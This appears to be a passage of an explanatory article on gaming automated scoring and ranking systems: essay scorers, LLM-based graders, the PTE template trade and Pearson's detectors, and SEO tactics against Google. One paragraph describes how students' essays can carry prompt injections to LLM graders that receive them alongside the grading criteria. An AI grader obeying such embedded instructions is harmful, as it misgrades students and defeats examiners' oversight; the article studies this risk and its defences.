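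Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, tested five scorers, ranging from a feature-based program to neural networks. They altered up to a quarter of each essay, for example by adding song lyrics, false statements or unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. The 200 people who graded essays before and after such changes lowered their scores by about three or four points on a ten-point scale. The scorers took off two points at most, and for some changes they added a point. The newer designs mostly failed to detect changes in an essay's meaning, though they were meant to capture more of it than a list of features does.

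### Language models as graders

Duplicating text, the oldest trick for raising an automated essay score, still works on some scorers that use language models. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, found that a scorer based on DeBERTa, a fairly small language model that they had trained further for grading essays, was highly susceptible to it. Pasting in a second copy of the essay raised the score by an average of 0.93 points on a 1-to-6 scale, according to Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*.

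Walsh and Ivan got the opposite result with their own scorer. It grades short answers about how to handle a difficult situation, such as two friends disagreeing over a group project's schedule. Models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series check whether an answer shows particular behaviors, such as suggesting a way to settle the conflict. A regression formula then combines the models' outputs into a score from 1 to 5. The scorer still adds up weighted features, but the features concern what the student suggests doing. The researchers altered 545 answers, which had an average score of 3.11.

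| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Add a second copy of the whole answer | 2.82 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Add a retelling of the situation | 3.12 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |
| Rewrite in very simple words and sentences | 2.89 |
| Rewrite in more complex words and sentences | 3.22 |
| Submit it for another question about the same skill | 2.38 |
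| Submit it for a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

The retelling made answers 77% longer but barely raised their scores. Random spelling errors had little effect until they reached about a third of characters, when the text was barely legible. Off-topic answers lost many points, although 65% of those about a different skill still scored above the minimum.

Two old tricks still raised scores slightly. The stock sentence raised the average by 0.17 points and narrowed the spread of scores, which suggests that weak answers gained more than strong ones. Answers with the most complex wording scored 0.33 points higher than those with the simplest. Some of that difference may come from lost content, because a language model rewrote the answers and the simplest versions were also shorter.

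These results are encouraging, but they come from one scorer, and both researchers work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test. The test also isn't meant to measure writing ability, so the designers could tell the models to look for other things. An English composition exam has to give credit for good vocabulary, so its grader can't avoid the problem of fancy words by ignoring vocabulary.

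Developers can also train a scorer to resist particular tricks. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) describes experiments with graders for medical education. Training that took gaming strategies into account made the graders much less susceptible, especially when the researchers combined several graders. GPT-4 also showed promise in recognizing the strategies. As with the BABEL detector, such training works best against tricks the developers already know.

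Unlike e-rater, graders that follow written instructions are vulnerable to prompt injections in students' essays. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) considered this risk in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, a study in which several models graded essays from a national trial exam in Estonia. The prompts contained the grading criteria followed by the student's essay, so the model would receive any instruction in the essay along with the real ones. A person reading the essay would notice such an instruction at once, so the risk arises mainly when no person reads it.

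The same study also found scoring errors unrelated to gaming. On a 27-point scale, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 12th graders' essays an average of 4.68 points higher than human graders did, and stricter instructions reduced the gap only to 4.27. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 9th graders' essays 3.66 points too low. A student's grade could therefore depend more on which model the school chose than on anything the student did to raise it.

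In *AI-assisted Writing* (2026), Hao, a research director at ETS, writes that AI writing tools challenge the assumptions behind existing scoring systems. Correct spelling and varied sentences helped predict a student's ability when the student had to produce them. If a writing assistant supplies them, they are weak evidence of that ability, even if the essay is better and the student never meant to fool anyone.

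### Automated scoring in state exams

Texas has used an automated engine to score written answers in its state exams, known as STAAR, since December 2023. People review about a quarter of the scores. A spokesperson for the state education agency said that grading everything by hand would take four to five times as many human scorers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). State officials stress that the engine differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT because it does not learn from one answer to the next. That doesn't make it harder to game, because coaches have more time to study a formula that never changes.

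Many schools doubt the grades, and requests to rescore written answers in the reading exams rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. After people rescored the 2026 answers, the state raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests. The engine had originally graded 58% of these answers and people 42%, although people handle only about a quarter of the grading. People therefore made more than their share of these errors, but the comparison may be unfair because they may get the harder answers and the schools choose which grades to challenge.

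Human grading alone also leads to many corrections. In Estonia, where two people grade each 12th-grade essay, 60% of the 96 appeals in 2024 led to a higher score, according to Karjus and colleagues. Estonia plans to move its 9th-grade exam onto computers in 2027, and the researchers think language models could help with the grading but not do it alone. The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate students as high-risk and requires human oversight, which Karjus and colleagues interpret as ruling out fully automated grading of important exams.

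Appeals are a poor check on gaming. A school can ask for a person to read an essay it thinks the engine has underrated, but nobody has a reason to appeal a score that is too high. If a Texas student gained two points by copying a paragraph, the rescoring figures would not show it.

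## Memorised essay templates and the detectors built to catch them

The best documented case of real test takers adapting to an automated scorer is the Pearson Test of English (PTE), a computer-based exam run by the British education company Pearson. The main version, PTE Academic, gives an overall score and separate scores for listening, reading, speaking and writing, each from 10 to 90. Pearson (2025) says more than 3,500 institutions trust the test. Undergraduate courses typically require an overall score of 51 to 60 and postgraduate courses 57 to 67, according to Pearson's *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide*.

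Britain and Australia also accept the test for visas. Until August 2025, an applicant to Australia needed at least 79 in every skill to prove "superior English", according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Superior English* page. Someone with 90 in three skills and 78 in writing did not qualify. The essay task, in which test takers answer a question in 200 to 300 words, makes up about 31% of the writing score on an average test, according to Pearson's *Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*.

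### How a template works

The PTE draws on a large pool of questions, so memorizing a finished essay for each one is impractical. Test takers can instead memorize a template, which is a text with gaps that they fill with words from the question. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, reprint one they found online. Its first sentence describes a "colossal upsurge" in how many people hold a certain belief, and the first gap is for that belief.

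Suppose the question is whether cities should ban private cars. The test taker writes "cities should ban private cars" in the first gap, "driving" and "freedom" in the next two, and "private car" in the last, where the template concludes that the benefits are too great to ignore. The other 225 or so words would be the same in an essay about school uniforms. They meet the 200-word minimum by themselves, and they supply the long words and obvious signposts that earlier scoring programs such as e-rater rewarded. They also include a grammatical error ("this only lead to"), which anyone who learns the template will probably repeat.

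Speaking templates are cruder. In the Describe Image task, test takers look at a picture or chart for 25 seconds and then talk about it for 40. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) gives an example in which the speaker calls the picture beautiful, mentions the time limit, and lists three colors and three numbers. Some people choose the colors and numbers before the exam, whether or not they appear in the picture. Hughes and Clesham note that the result does not score particularly well.

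### The coaching trade

Washback is researchers' term for the effect of a test on teaching and learning. It is positive when preparing for the test also improves students' English, and negative when students practice for the score and neglect the language.

Kim (2021), in *Prepping for the TOEFL iBT Writing test, Gangnam style*, interviewed four Korean students who were preparing for the TOEFL, a rival exam from ETS. They described hagwons, private cram schools where teachers gave them ideas for arguments, feedback on their writing, and templates to memorise. According to the blog TOEFL Resources, whose author is based in Korea, such a template can be 300 to 350 words long, and the student adds only 20 or 30. Tutors write different templates for each student to make ETS less likely to notice. The blogger wrote a sample template in about ten minutes and thought it might fit only a tenth of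 the practice questions. Tutors therefore give each student several templates, with interchangeable paragraphs about benefits such as jobs, health and family.

PTE coaches sell similar help. Zou, Zheng and Wang (2025), in *A Case Study of Washback and Test Preparation*, interviewed ten Chinese test takers, half of whom had taken preparation classes. Most classes offered past questions, strategies for each task and some template responses. The students thought the classes had raised their scores but had focused much more on scores than on improving their English.

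Some coaching is based on folk theories about the scoring software. Hughes and Clesham report that test takers imitate a British accent, talk like robots or speak unnaturally fast because coaches have told them the software gives higher scores to these ways of speaking. Other coaches teach students to fill every silence with repeated phrases, or to repeat only part of a sentence when asked to repeat all of it, because each extra word is another chance to make a mistake.

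Hughes and Clesham attribute this advice to false assumptions about the scoring, but they do not report testing whether any of it works. Repeating only part of a sentence may be more sensible than it sounds. Under Pearson's 2025 rules, a test taker who repeats at least half the words in the right order gets 2 of the 3 points for content, and can also get up to 5 points each for pronunciation and fluency. Someone who stumbles over long sentences might therefore lose fewer points by stopping early. The advice about accent is harder to defend, since Pearson designed its speech scorer for people from many language backgrounds.

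### Does coaching raise scores?

Knoch, Huisman and colleagues (2020), in *Drawing on repeat test takers to study test preparation practices*, interviewed 60 people who had recently taken PTE Academic more than once. These test takers changed how they prepared depending on their previous results. Significant improvements were most common in speaking, where some of their strategies were unrelated to speaking ability. As Zou and colleagues describe the study, many had tried to improve their fluency, often because friends or coaches suggested that faster speech scored higher. Many also practiced by talking to voice recognition systems such as Google's. The interviews cannot show which strategies worked, because repeat test takers also become familiar with the test and may have learned more English between attempts. Pearson funded both this study and the one by Zou and colleagues.

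*Teaching to the test* (Trenkic and Hu, 2021), an experiment on another exam, the IELTS, compared 45 students at a large coaching center in Shanghai with 44 similar people who were not preparing for the exam. Both groups took old IELTS papers and three other measures of English, then took them again four weeks later. In between, the coached students spent 18 hours on each of the four skills. They studied past papers and test-taking strategies, and memorized paragraphs they could reuse for similar topics.

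| Test | Average gain, coached | Average gain, not coached |
|---|---|---|
| IELTS listening (out of 9) | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| IELTS reading (out of 9) | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| IELTS speaking (out of 9) | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| IELTS writing (out of 9) | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| IELTS overall (out of 9) | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Oxford placement test (out of 120) | 1.71 | 1.95 |
| Vocabulary (out of 60) | −0.33 | 1.01 |

Coaching added about half a point to the overall IELTS score, which can be enough to get a student into a university. It did not produce a comparable gain on the other tests. The memorized paragraphs can't explain most of the IELTS gain, because scores rose most in listening and reading, where students have nothing to recite. Familiarity with the exam papers and tricks for finding answers probably mattered more.

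Trenkic and Hu did not assign people to the two groups at random. Their other tests measured vocabulary, grammar and comprehension, not essay writing, so they could have missed a real improvement in writing. Trenkic and Hu think this unlikely, because academic writing depends on general knowledge of the language. In an earlier study of 153 Chinese students at British universities, they found that coached students did worse on other English tests than uncoached students with the same IELTS score. Experienced instructors graded the writing and speaking in the Shanghai experiment, so coaching can raise scores even when people do the grading.

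### Pearson's detector

Since the PTE's launch in 2009, its software has given zero to answers that are completely off-topic, too short or unintelligible. This rule caught simple templates, but a better template looks relevant to the question when its gaps are filled with the right words. In 2022 Pearson added a template detector for essays and for two speaking tasks, Describe Image and Retell Lecture. Hughes and Clesham describe how the company built it.

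Software compared a large number of past essays and extracted the passages that many shared. Researchers removed common phrases that any essay might contain and traced each remaining template to a coaching website or a forum for test takers. Pearson then trained a model on answers that people had labeled for gaming. The model gives each new answer a gaming score from 0, for no evidence of gaming, to 1, for significant evidence. The score depends on how closely the answer resembles known templates, how densely the templated text is packed, how much the test taker has added, and whether the whole answer is coherent. An answer with a gaming score above a set threshold got zero points.

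To check the essay detector, two people independently judged 2,000 randomly selected essays without seeing the gaming scores. They agreed on 1,530, including 16 that both had passed but the detector had flagged. Pearson re-examined these 16 and decided that the detector had been right about all of them, because each contained a lot of text from known templates. In a similar check of 1,000 spoken answers, the two people agreed on 823, and the detector had flagged none that both had passed.

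The 16 disputed flags amount to about 1% of the 1,530 essays, but this leaves out the 470 essays on which the two people disagreed, presumably the hardest cases. Hughes and Clesham also don't report how many essays the detector flagged in total. Sixteen disputes would be alarming if it flagged 100 essays, but would matter much less if it flagged 1,000. The second examination was also not blind, since its purpose was to see whether the flags could be justified.

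Pearson had set the detector's threshold high to avoid punishing honest test takers, so moderately templated answers could still get through. In 2024 it added human raters to score the content of the two speaking tasks. The raters see whether the detector found significant, some, or little to no evidence of gaming. If a rater and the software disagree on the content score, a senior rater decides. In a trial with 998 people, speaking scores with and without the human raters correlated at 0.95. That is weak evidence about template users, because a correlation can stay high even if a few people's scores fall sharply.

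In August 2025 Pearson extended human review of content to seven of the 22 question types, including the essay, according to its *PTE changes 2025*. People also review an essay's structure and range of language, while software alone still scores pronunciation and fluency. The scoring guide now gives an essay with "largely generic statements" a content score of 2 out of 6, so a rater can mark down a vague essay without proving that the test taker memorised it.

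Australia changed its requirements on the same day. "Superior English" now requires 69 in listening, 70 in reading, 85 in writing and 88 in speaking. The required scores rose for writing and speaking, where memorized answers are most useful, but this is not good evidence that templates had inflated the old scores. The test had changed too, and Pearson's *New DHA visa requirements for PTE Academic* says the department itself decided on the new numbers, based on research data that Pearson shared.

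### Detection and decay

Samant and colleagues at Pearson give a more detailed account of an essay detector and what happened after its release. The detector slides a small window along the essay and compares each run of words with the question and with a list of known templates, allowing for small differences in spelling. It then calculates the number and percentage of words that don't match a template, that don't match the question, and that match neither. A statistical model uses these six features to decide whether the essay is heavily templated. Because the features don't depend on particular phrases, Pearson can add a new template to the list without retraining the model.

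The researchers trained the model on 213 essays and tested it on another 106. Experts had classed 55 of the test essays as heavily templated. The model flagged 32 essays, all of them among those 55:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{32}{32} = 100\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{32}{55} \approx 58.2\%$$

Precision is the share of flags that were correct, and recall is the share of heavily templated essays that the model caught. The model missed some essays because their templated language was less extensive, and others because their templates were not on the list. Its precision was perfect, but there were only 51 essays that it could have wrongly flagged. A model that wrongly flags one such essay in twenty would still have about a 7% chance of flagging none of the 51.

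In real exams, the share of answers that Pearson's first model flagged fell steadily after its release. The researchers suspected that test takers had switched to new templates rather than given them up. Recent answers supported this, as did social media, where influencers and forum users were discussing how the "algorithm had changed". Pearson then expanded its list and updated the model. Over several months, detection jumped with each new release and then declined until the next one, much as the value of a ranking signal can decline between a search engine's rule changes.

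The jumps are good evidence that many people had not stopped using templates, because an updated detector could find them again. But a release might also catch more answers because the new model is more sensitive, and some of each decline could come from people who did stop. Samant and colleagues redacted the dates and percentages from their graph to protect proprietary information, so readers cannot tell how much detection fell, how long coaches took to adapt, or whether template use declined over the whole period. Pearson was also judging its own test, and it has a commercial interest in showing that it can catch gaming.

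Samant and colleagues found that people making online videos increasingly warned test takers that a template alone would not get a high score, and told them to address the question, put more than single words in the gaps and check their grammar. If people follow this advice, the detector has led them to write better. However, a person who puts more words in the gaps is still using a template, and the researchers did not count the videos or measure anyone's English.

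Coaching companies have also changed what they sell. E2Language's *PTE in 2026* tells students that templates are obsolete and offers "flexible frameworks, not rigid scripts". It also warns that Pearson's software can flag the flat rhythm of a memorized speech. Hughes and Clesham don't list rhythm among the features, so this may be another guess about how the software works. In September, Pearson (2026) launched a preparation tool that uses AI to score every practice question instantly. Quick feedback should help people who want to improve their English, but it could also make it easier to compare versions of a script.

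### Where a stock phrase becomes a template

No sharp line separates a template from ordinary good organization. Hughes and Clesham point out that an essay without any common phrases such as "in conclusion" or "on the contrary" would be harder to follow. Pearson's scoring guide gives credit for a well-developed introduction and conclusion and for varied connecting phrases, all of which a template provides. A teacher who has students learn ten ways to introduce a counterargument is teaching them something they can use at university. The same teacher could add a few more memorized sentences each week until the students had a whole essay.

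Under Pearson's rules, human raters adjust a score for gaming only if a significant part of the answer is memorized and the rest neither addresses the question adequately nor shows a good-faith attempt to answer it. A 250-word essay about cars with 60 words of stock phrases has 190 words left for an argument, while the "colossal upsurge" template leaves about ten. Most people would treat these two essays differently, but an essay with 120 memorized words and a decent argument in the other 130 is harder to judge.

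Trained raters often disagree about such cases. In the validation Hughes and Clesham describe, the two raters disagreed on 23.5% of the essays and 17.7% of the spoken answers. Samant and colleagues separately report that two readings of 4,000 essays agreed 77.25% of the time. About 71% of the essays were marked as containing templates in each reading, so agreement by chance would be about 59%, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.446. These disagreements make an automatic zero hard to justify near the threshold, where a slightly higher gaming score can lose a test taker every point for the essay.

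Some of the disagreement comes from what raters have read. Samant and colleagues explain that a rater who sees a template for the first time often gives the writer the benefit of the doubt, and recognizes it only after reading nearly the same words in several essays. Software can compare far more essays than a person can, but it too relies on repetition. It detects text that other people have used, so it may miss an essay that a student writes, learns by heart and adapts in the exam. It may also miss the personalized templates of expensive Korean tutors, which never appear on the public web, as TOEFL Resources notes in a post about Pearson's detector.

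## Web pages written for search rankings

*Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) values the search engine optimization (SEO) industry, which helps websites rank higher in search results, at $80 billion. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 estimate by Dirk Lewandowski and colleagues that at least 80% of web pages use SEO in some form. Much of this is harmless, such as making a page load faster, but SEO has also produced a lot of text that nobody would have written for a human reader.

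### Repeated words

The simplest way to rank pages is to count how often each one contains the words of the query. Under that rule, a page that contains "shoes" twenty times ranks above one that contains it five times, and a shop can raise its page's rank by repeating the word. Google calls this keyword stuffing. Its spam policies include a sample paragraph that uses the phrase "unlimited app store credit" in three of its four sentences.

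The BM25 formula, which researchers in London developed in the 1990s, gives less credit for each repetition. If we ignore the length of the page, it multiplies the weight of a query word by this factor:

$$\frac{f(k+1)}{f+k}$$

Here f is the number of times the word appears on the page, and k is a constant, often 1.2.

| Uses of the word | Credit under a raw count | Credit under BM25 |
|---|---|---|
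| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.77 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.08 |

A word used twenty times gets a factor of 20 × 2.2 / 21.2, or about 2.08. The factor never reaches 2.2, however often the word appears. In the full formula, a word also counts for less on a long page than on a short one, which reduces the benefit of padding.

A writer who understood BM25 would stop repeating one word and start adding others. For the query "cheap running shoes", twenty uses of "shoes" score 2.08, but one use of each word scores 3.00 if the three words have equal weight. This encourages writers to use searchers' words, which often helps readers, but also to include every word that anyone might type. Google's policy gives the example of a block of text listing every city a page is trying to rank for. Some owners instead make a nearly identical page for each city, which Google prohibits as "doorway abuse".

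### Links and link farms

A shop can write whatever it likes on its own pages, so search engines also looked for evidence from other people. PageRank, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed at Stanford before they founded Google, treats a link as a recommendation. A link counts for more if it comes from a page that has many good links itself. In the original formula, the score of a page p is:

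$$PR(p) = (1-d) + d\sum_{q \to p}\frac{PR(q)}{L(q)}$$

The sum covers every page q that links to p. L(q) is the number of links on page q, so a page with many links passes on little through each one. The constant d is usually 0.85.

A page with no incoming links scores 0.15. Suppose someone creates 100 such pages and puts a single link to their shop on each. The shop's score becomes 0.15 + 0.85 × 100 × 0.15 = 12.9, which is 86 times its original score. The 100 pages are called a link farm, and they raise the shop's score even if nobody reads them. People also trade in links from established sites because one link from a high-scoring page can replace many from a farm. If a page that scores 12.9 has only one link, that link is worth as much as 86 links from the farm.

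Link spam is probably the most common SEO tactic that breaks search engines' rules, according to *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions*. *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of a newer kind of spam, cites earlier research on link networks, hacked sites and private blog networks, which are groups of blogs run to link to other sites. Getting links usually means running or breaking into websites, which takes more work than repeating a word. Links are therefore better evidence of quality than repeated words, but people can still fake them.

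The trade in links also created new kinds of writing. Google's policy lists guest articles stuffed with keyword links, reviews written in exchange for a free product, and forum comments posted only for their signatures. In Google's example of such a comment, a user named Paul thanks another user for the "great info" and signs off with "best pizza san diego".

### Google's updates and what followed

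Google released Panda, its first major update against low-quality writing, in 2011. It lowered the rankings of sites with thin or copied articles, including "content farms", which paid writers very little to answer popular searches. Penguin followed in 2012 and targeted link spam. Google later built both into its main ranking systems.

These updates made it harder for a cheap new site to rank well, but publishers could still use the reputation of an old one. Some bought expired web addresses and inherited the links that other people had made to the previous sites. Google gives the example of casino content on the former site of an elementary school. Others paid to publish on sites that already ranked well.

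In August 2022 Google launched the helpful content update to demote pages written for search engines rather than readers. Later updates had the same aim, and some site owners said the updates had demoted honest sites too. One complained, according to Search Engine Journal, that nine months had passed without a single legitimate site recovering. Google acknowledged that its systems weren't perfect. Such complaints can't show how often Google was wrong, because the owner of a bad site may also think it is good.

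The spread of language models led Google to reconsider its rule against automatically generated content. In April 2022, Google's John Mueller said that text from machine learning tools was "still automatically generated content" and broke the guidelines (Rijo, *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse*, 2026). In February 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, Google told creators to aim for original, high-quality content, however they produced it. They could use AI, but not mainly to manipulate rankings (Google, 2023).

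In a November 2023 post, the marketer Jake Ward described an "SEO heist" he had carried out for the startup Causal. He had taken the list of pages from Exceljet, a site of spreadsheet tutorials, and used AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics. He claimed the articles brought in 3.6 million visits. Rijo reports that Causal had about 610,000 visits in early October but only 190,000 by the middle of December. Some of that fall may have come before Ward's post, so it isn't clear that the publicity caused it.

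Google's *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) announced three new policies in March 2024:

- Scaled content abuse is producing many pages to boost rankings, "whether automation, humans or a combination are involved".
- Expired domain abuse is buying an old web address so that poor content can benefit from its reputation.
- Site reputation abuse is publishing third-party content on an established site mainly to exploit that site's ranking.

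The first policy changed the test from how pages were made to why they were made. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explains that it isn't always clear whether low-quality content comes purely from automation. But purpose is also hard to determine, and Google has never said how many pages are too many. A publisher with 1,800 AI-written articles can say that each one answers a question people really ask.

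In April 2024, Google reported that its updates had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%, compared with the 40% it had expected. It based the forecast on its own evaluations and did not explain in the announcement how it identified low-quality content, so outsiders can't check either figure.

### The rules on AI-written pages in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Google changed its definition of spam from a kind of web content to "techniques used to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Goes After Spam Practices vs Spam Content* (2025). In guidance on AI content from the same spring, Google recommends using AI to research a topic and add structure to original work, but warns against using it to generate many pages that add nothing for users.

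According to Google's *Latest documentation updates*, the company clarified in May 2026 that its spam policies also apply to the AI-written answers in its search results. By then some site owners were writing a separate page for every way a person, or Google's own AI, might phrase a question. Google tells them that doing this mainly to manipulate rankings or AI answers is scaled content abuse. It also says its systems can recognize a relevant page even if the wording doesn't match the query. If so, the old reason for covering every possible phrase has largely gone, although site owners have only Google's statement to rely on.

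*Google Updates AI Content Guidelines* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that on October 1, 2026 Google told publishers to "manually factcheck and review all AI-generated content" before publishing it. Fact-checking is slow, so a publisher who obeyed would lose much of the advantage of producing thousands of pages cheaply. But Google can't tell from a page whether anyone checked it, and can at best notice the errors that remain.

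Enforcement has become more frequent. Google released four spam updates in the first nine months of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). Lily Ray considers mass-produced AI content the most common factor in the penalties she examined that year. The consultancy GSQi describes one site that disappeared from the results for more than 14,000 queries after the August update. Its owner had added large amounts of text to the bottom of its pages, and a detector rated this text as almost certainly AI-written. Such cases are weak evidence about what Google penalizes, because the site also had other problems, detectors make mistakes, and consultants mostly see sites that have lost traffic. Ray and GSQi also sell advice on recovering from penalties.

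Google also seems to be making it harder for writers to learn what works. Many SEO companies use software called rank trackers, which send automated queries to see where a page appears, although Google's policies prohibit such queries. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarizes trade press reports that Google has served altered results to suspected trackers since September 2026, replacing the sites they follow with social media sites and forums. One company found this on 8% of the pages it collected, and another estimated between 5% and 20%, depending on the tracker. A writer who relies on this data may drop a change that worked or keep one that didn't. The altered results could also mislead researchers, who often collect search results with similar software.

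On August 30, 2026, Google stopped applying manual demotions under its site reputation policy to results for users in the European Economic Area, while trying to settle a case under the EU's Digital Markets Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*). Google may instead rank outside material separately from the rest of the site, so that a casino page on a medical site competes with other casino pages. The page would then not benefit from the medical site's reputation, and Google would not need to penalize it. If this works, a casino would have little reason to pay for the space.

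### A year of product searches

Bevendorff and colleagues tracked this contest by collecting the top 20 results for 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils". They ran the searches on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that shows Google's results, first in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. In total, they analyzed 6.6 million results.

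The researchers chose product reviews because many contain affiliate links, which pay the site a commission when a reader buys something through them. A site can earn more by improving its ranking than by testing the products. The researchers counted affiliate links and measured how long, readable, repetitive and structured each page was. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine that uses the BM25 ranking formula to search a collection of 200 million popular web pages.

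Affiliate links appeared on 29% of the pages from Startpage, 42% from Bing, 41% from DuckDuckGo and 18% from ChatNoir, compared with 2.35% of pages in the whole web collection. These figures don't support the claim in the study's abstract that "the majority of all search results" use affiliate marketing.

Two of the researchers also sorted the most common sites by type.

| Type of site | Startpage (Google) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
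|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic review site | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Magazine or newspaper | 14 | 14 | 17 | 2 |
| Review farm | 7 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Spam | 4 | 14 | 19 | 1 |
| Web shop | 14 | 9 | 10 | 15 |
| Social media | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Other | 0 | 11 | 0 | 4 |

A review farm publishes low-effort lists of products with a little editorial content, while a spam site has no real editorial content. The boundaries were blurry, and the two researchers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the sites. Still, they found very few sites that really tested products.

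ChatNoir had the least spam, although its ranking formula, BM25, is much simpler than Google's. One explanation is that nobody writes pages to rank well on ChatNoir. If it had Google's users, SEO companies would study it too, and BM25 alone would give it little protection. The researchers also suggest other explanations, such as that ChatNoir is worse at finding reviews or has fewer of them to find.

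Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links, longer text and more repetitive language. The correlation between a page's position and its number of affiliate links was −0.99, but the researchers calculated this from the average at each of the 20 positions. Individual pages varied so much that the number of affiliate links was a poor predictor of where any one page would rank.

The correlation also doesn't show that SEO put those pages at the top. Someone who searches for "best headphones" presumably wants reviews, and the engines ranked reviews above other pages. Since reviews often have affiliate links, an engine that SEO didn't influence might produce a similar pattern.

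The evidence on text quality is weaker. One of the main measures was the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total. Reviews with affiliate links had the lowest ratio, which the researchers treat as a strong sign of lower quality. However, the ratio falls as a text gets longer, because writers have to reuse words such as "the", and higher-ranked pages were longer. A careful 3,000-word comparison of headphones could have a lower ratio than a careless 300-word one. The researchers also looked at some pages themselves, and they describe lists of products with a bit of filler text under each.

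The study gives better evidence about Google's updates. Spam sites often disappeared from Google's results within two weeks of an update, and the number of affiliate links on the most heavily monetized pages fell. The spam sites and affiliate links then tended to return gradually until the next update. Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. Bing's results improved more, but they had started out worse. The type-token ratio fell over the year on all the engines, though for the reason above this may not mean that the writing got worse.

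Google replied that the study looked only at product reviews and did not reflect the overall quality of its search results. It also pointed out that the study had found improvement, and had found Google better than its competitors. All of this is true, and the researchers had chosen product reviews because they expected them to be vulnerable. But people use these reviews to decide what to buy, so the problem matters even if other searches, such as those for train times, work perfectly.

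*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), a later study of the warnings Google shows when good results are scarce, looked beyond product reviews and compared search results collected from October 2023 onward. Google completed three core updates and two spam updates during the study, and none seems to have had a large effect on the average quality of the domains in the results, even though only 35.7% of the pages for a typical query were still there after five months. This doesn't refute Google's claim of a 45% reduction, because the study rated whole domains. If Google removed a respected newspaper's bad casino page from its results, the newspaper's rating wouldn't show it.

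### Competitions between authors

On the real web, researchers can't see why an author changed a page, and they can't stop Google from changing its formula at the same time. Oren Kurland, Moshe Tennenholtz and their colleagues in Israel have avoided both problems by running competitions. *CSP* (2025) describes the usual setup. Each author starts with a document from the organizers and tries to rank highly for a particular query. In every round, the authors edit their documents and a program ranks the documents. The authors see the ranking and can read their rivals' documents before editing again.

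In the competitions that Nimrod Raifer, Fiana Raiber, Tennenholtz and Kurland reported in 2017, people wrote the documents without generative AI. They mainly tried to make their documents more like those that had ranked highly in earlier rounds. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) found a similar pattern when each document competed for several queries at once, though the writers could use AI tools. In more recent competitions, AI agents have replaced the human writers.

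Copying the winner makes sense for an author who doesn't know the formula. The winning document is the one text that the program has shown it prefers to all the others. Raifer and colleagues supported the strategy with game theory, but a simpler calculation gives the basic idea. Suppose the program scores documents by adding up weighted features, and that your document scores S(x) while the winner scores S(w). If you change every feature of yours by a fraction t of the distance to the winner's, your new score is:

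$$S(x) + t\,[S(w) - S(x)]$$

If your page scores 6, the winning page scores 10, and you revise yours to be halfway between the two, it will score 8. You can do this without knowing any of the ranking function's weights. An author who tries new ideas instead might beat the current winner, but might also fall further behind.

Copying alone can't get you past 10, so an ambitious author copies the winner and adds something small, such as one more use of a query word. The others copy the new winner in the next round. The documents therefore become more alike, as *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) notes in its review of this research. For a reader, five versions of the same page are hardly more useful than one. If the first winner got a fact wrong or left out something important, the others may do the same.

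A search engine can reduce the variety of what people write by always putting the page most likely to be relevant first. That rule, called the probability ranking principle, works well for a fixed collection of pages, but researchers have used game theory to show that it is not always the best rule when authors respond to the ranking. Suppose 60% of people who search for "jaguar" want the car and 40% want the animal. If the engine always puts car pages on top, a zoologist who wants visitors has a reason to write about cars, and soon there may be no good page about the animal. An engine that sometimes put the animal first would serve most searchers slightly worse in the short term, but it would give the zoologist a reason to keep writing about the animal.

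People copied the winners in these controlled competitions, but copying works less easily on the web. The competitions ranked pages only by their text, while search engines can also consider links and reputation, which are much harder to copy. Google also prohibits republishing someone else's page with minor changes. On the other hand, an online publisher may have far more money at stake than a participant in an experiment, and so more reason to copy.

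### Headings, magazines and readers

Bevendorff and colleagues found signs of similar blandness on real pages. Headings on higher-ranked pages contained more keywords but were less specific to the text below them. A heading such as "Best Headphones: Our Top Picks" would fit almost any page about headphones. Google now discourages this style. In its guide to AI search, it gives "7 Tips for First-Time Homebuyers" as an example of content that anyone could have written, and prefers a first-hand account titled "Why We Waived the Inspection & Saved Money: A Look Inside the Sewer Line". The second title is more interesting, but someone who needs general advice on buying a house might reasonably click on the first.

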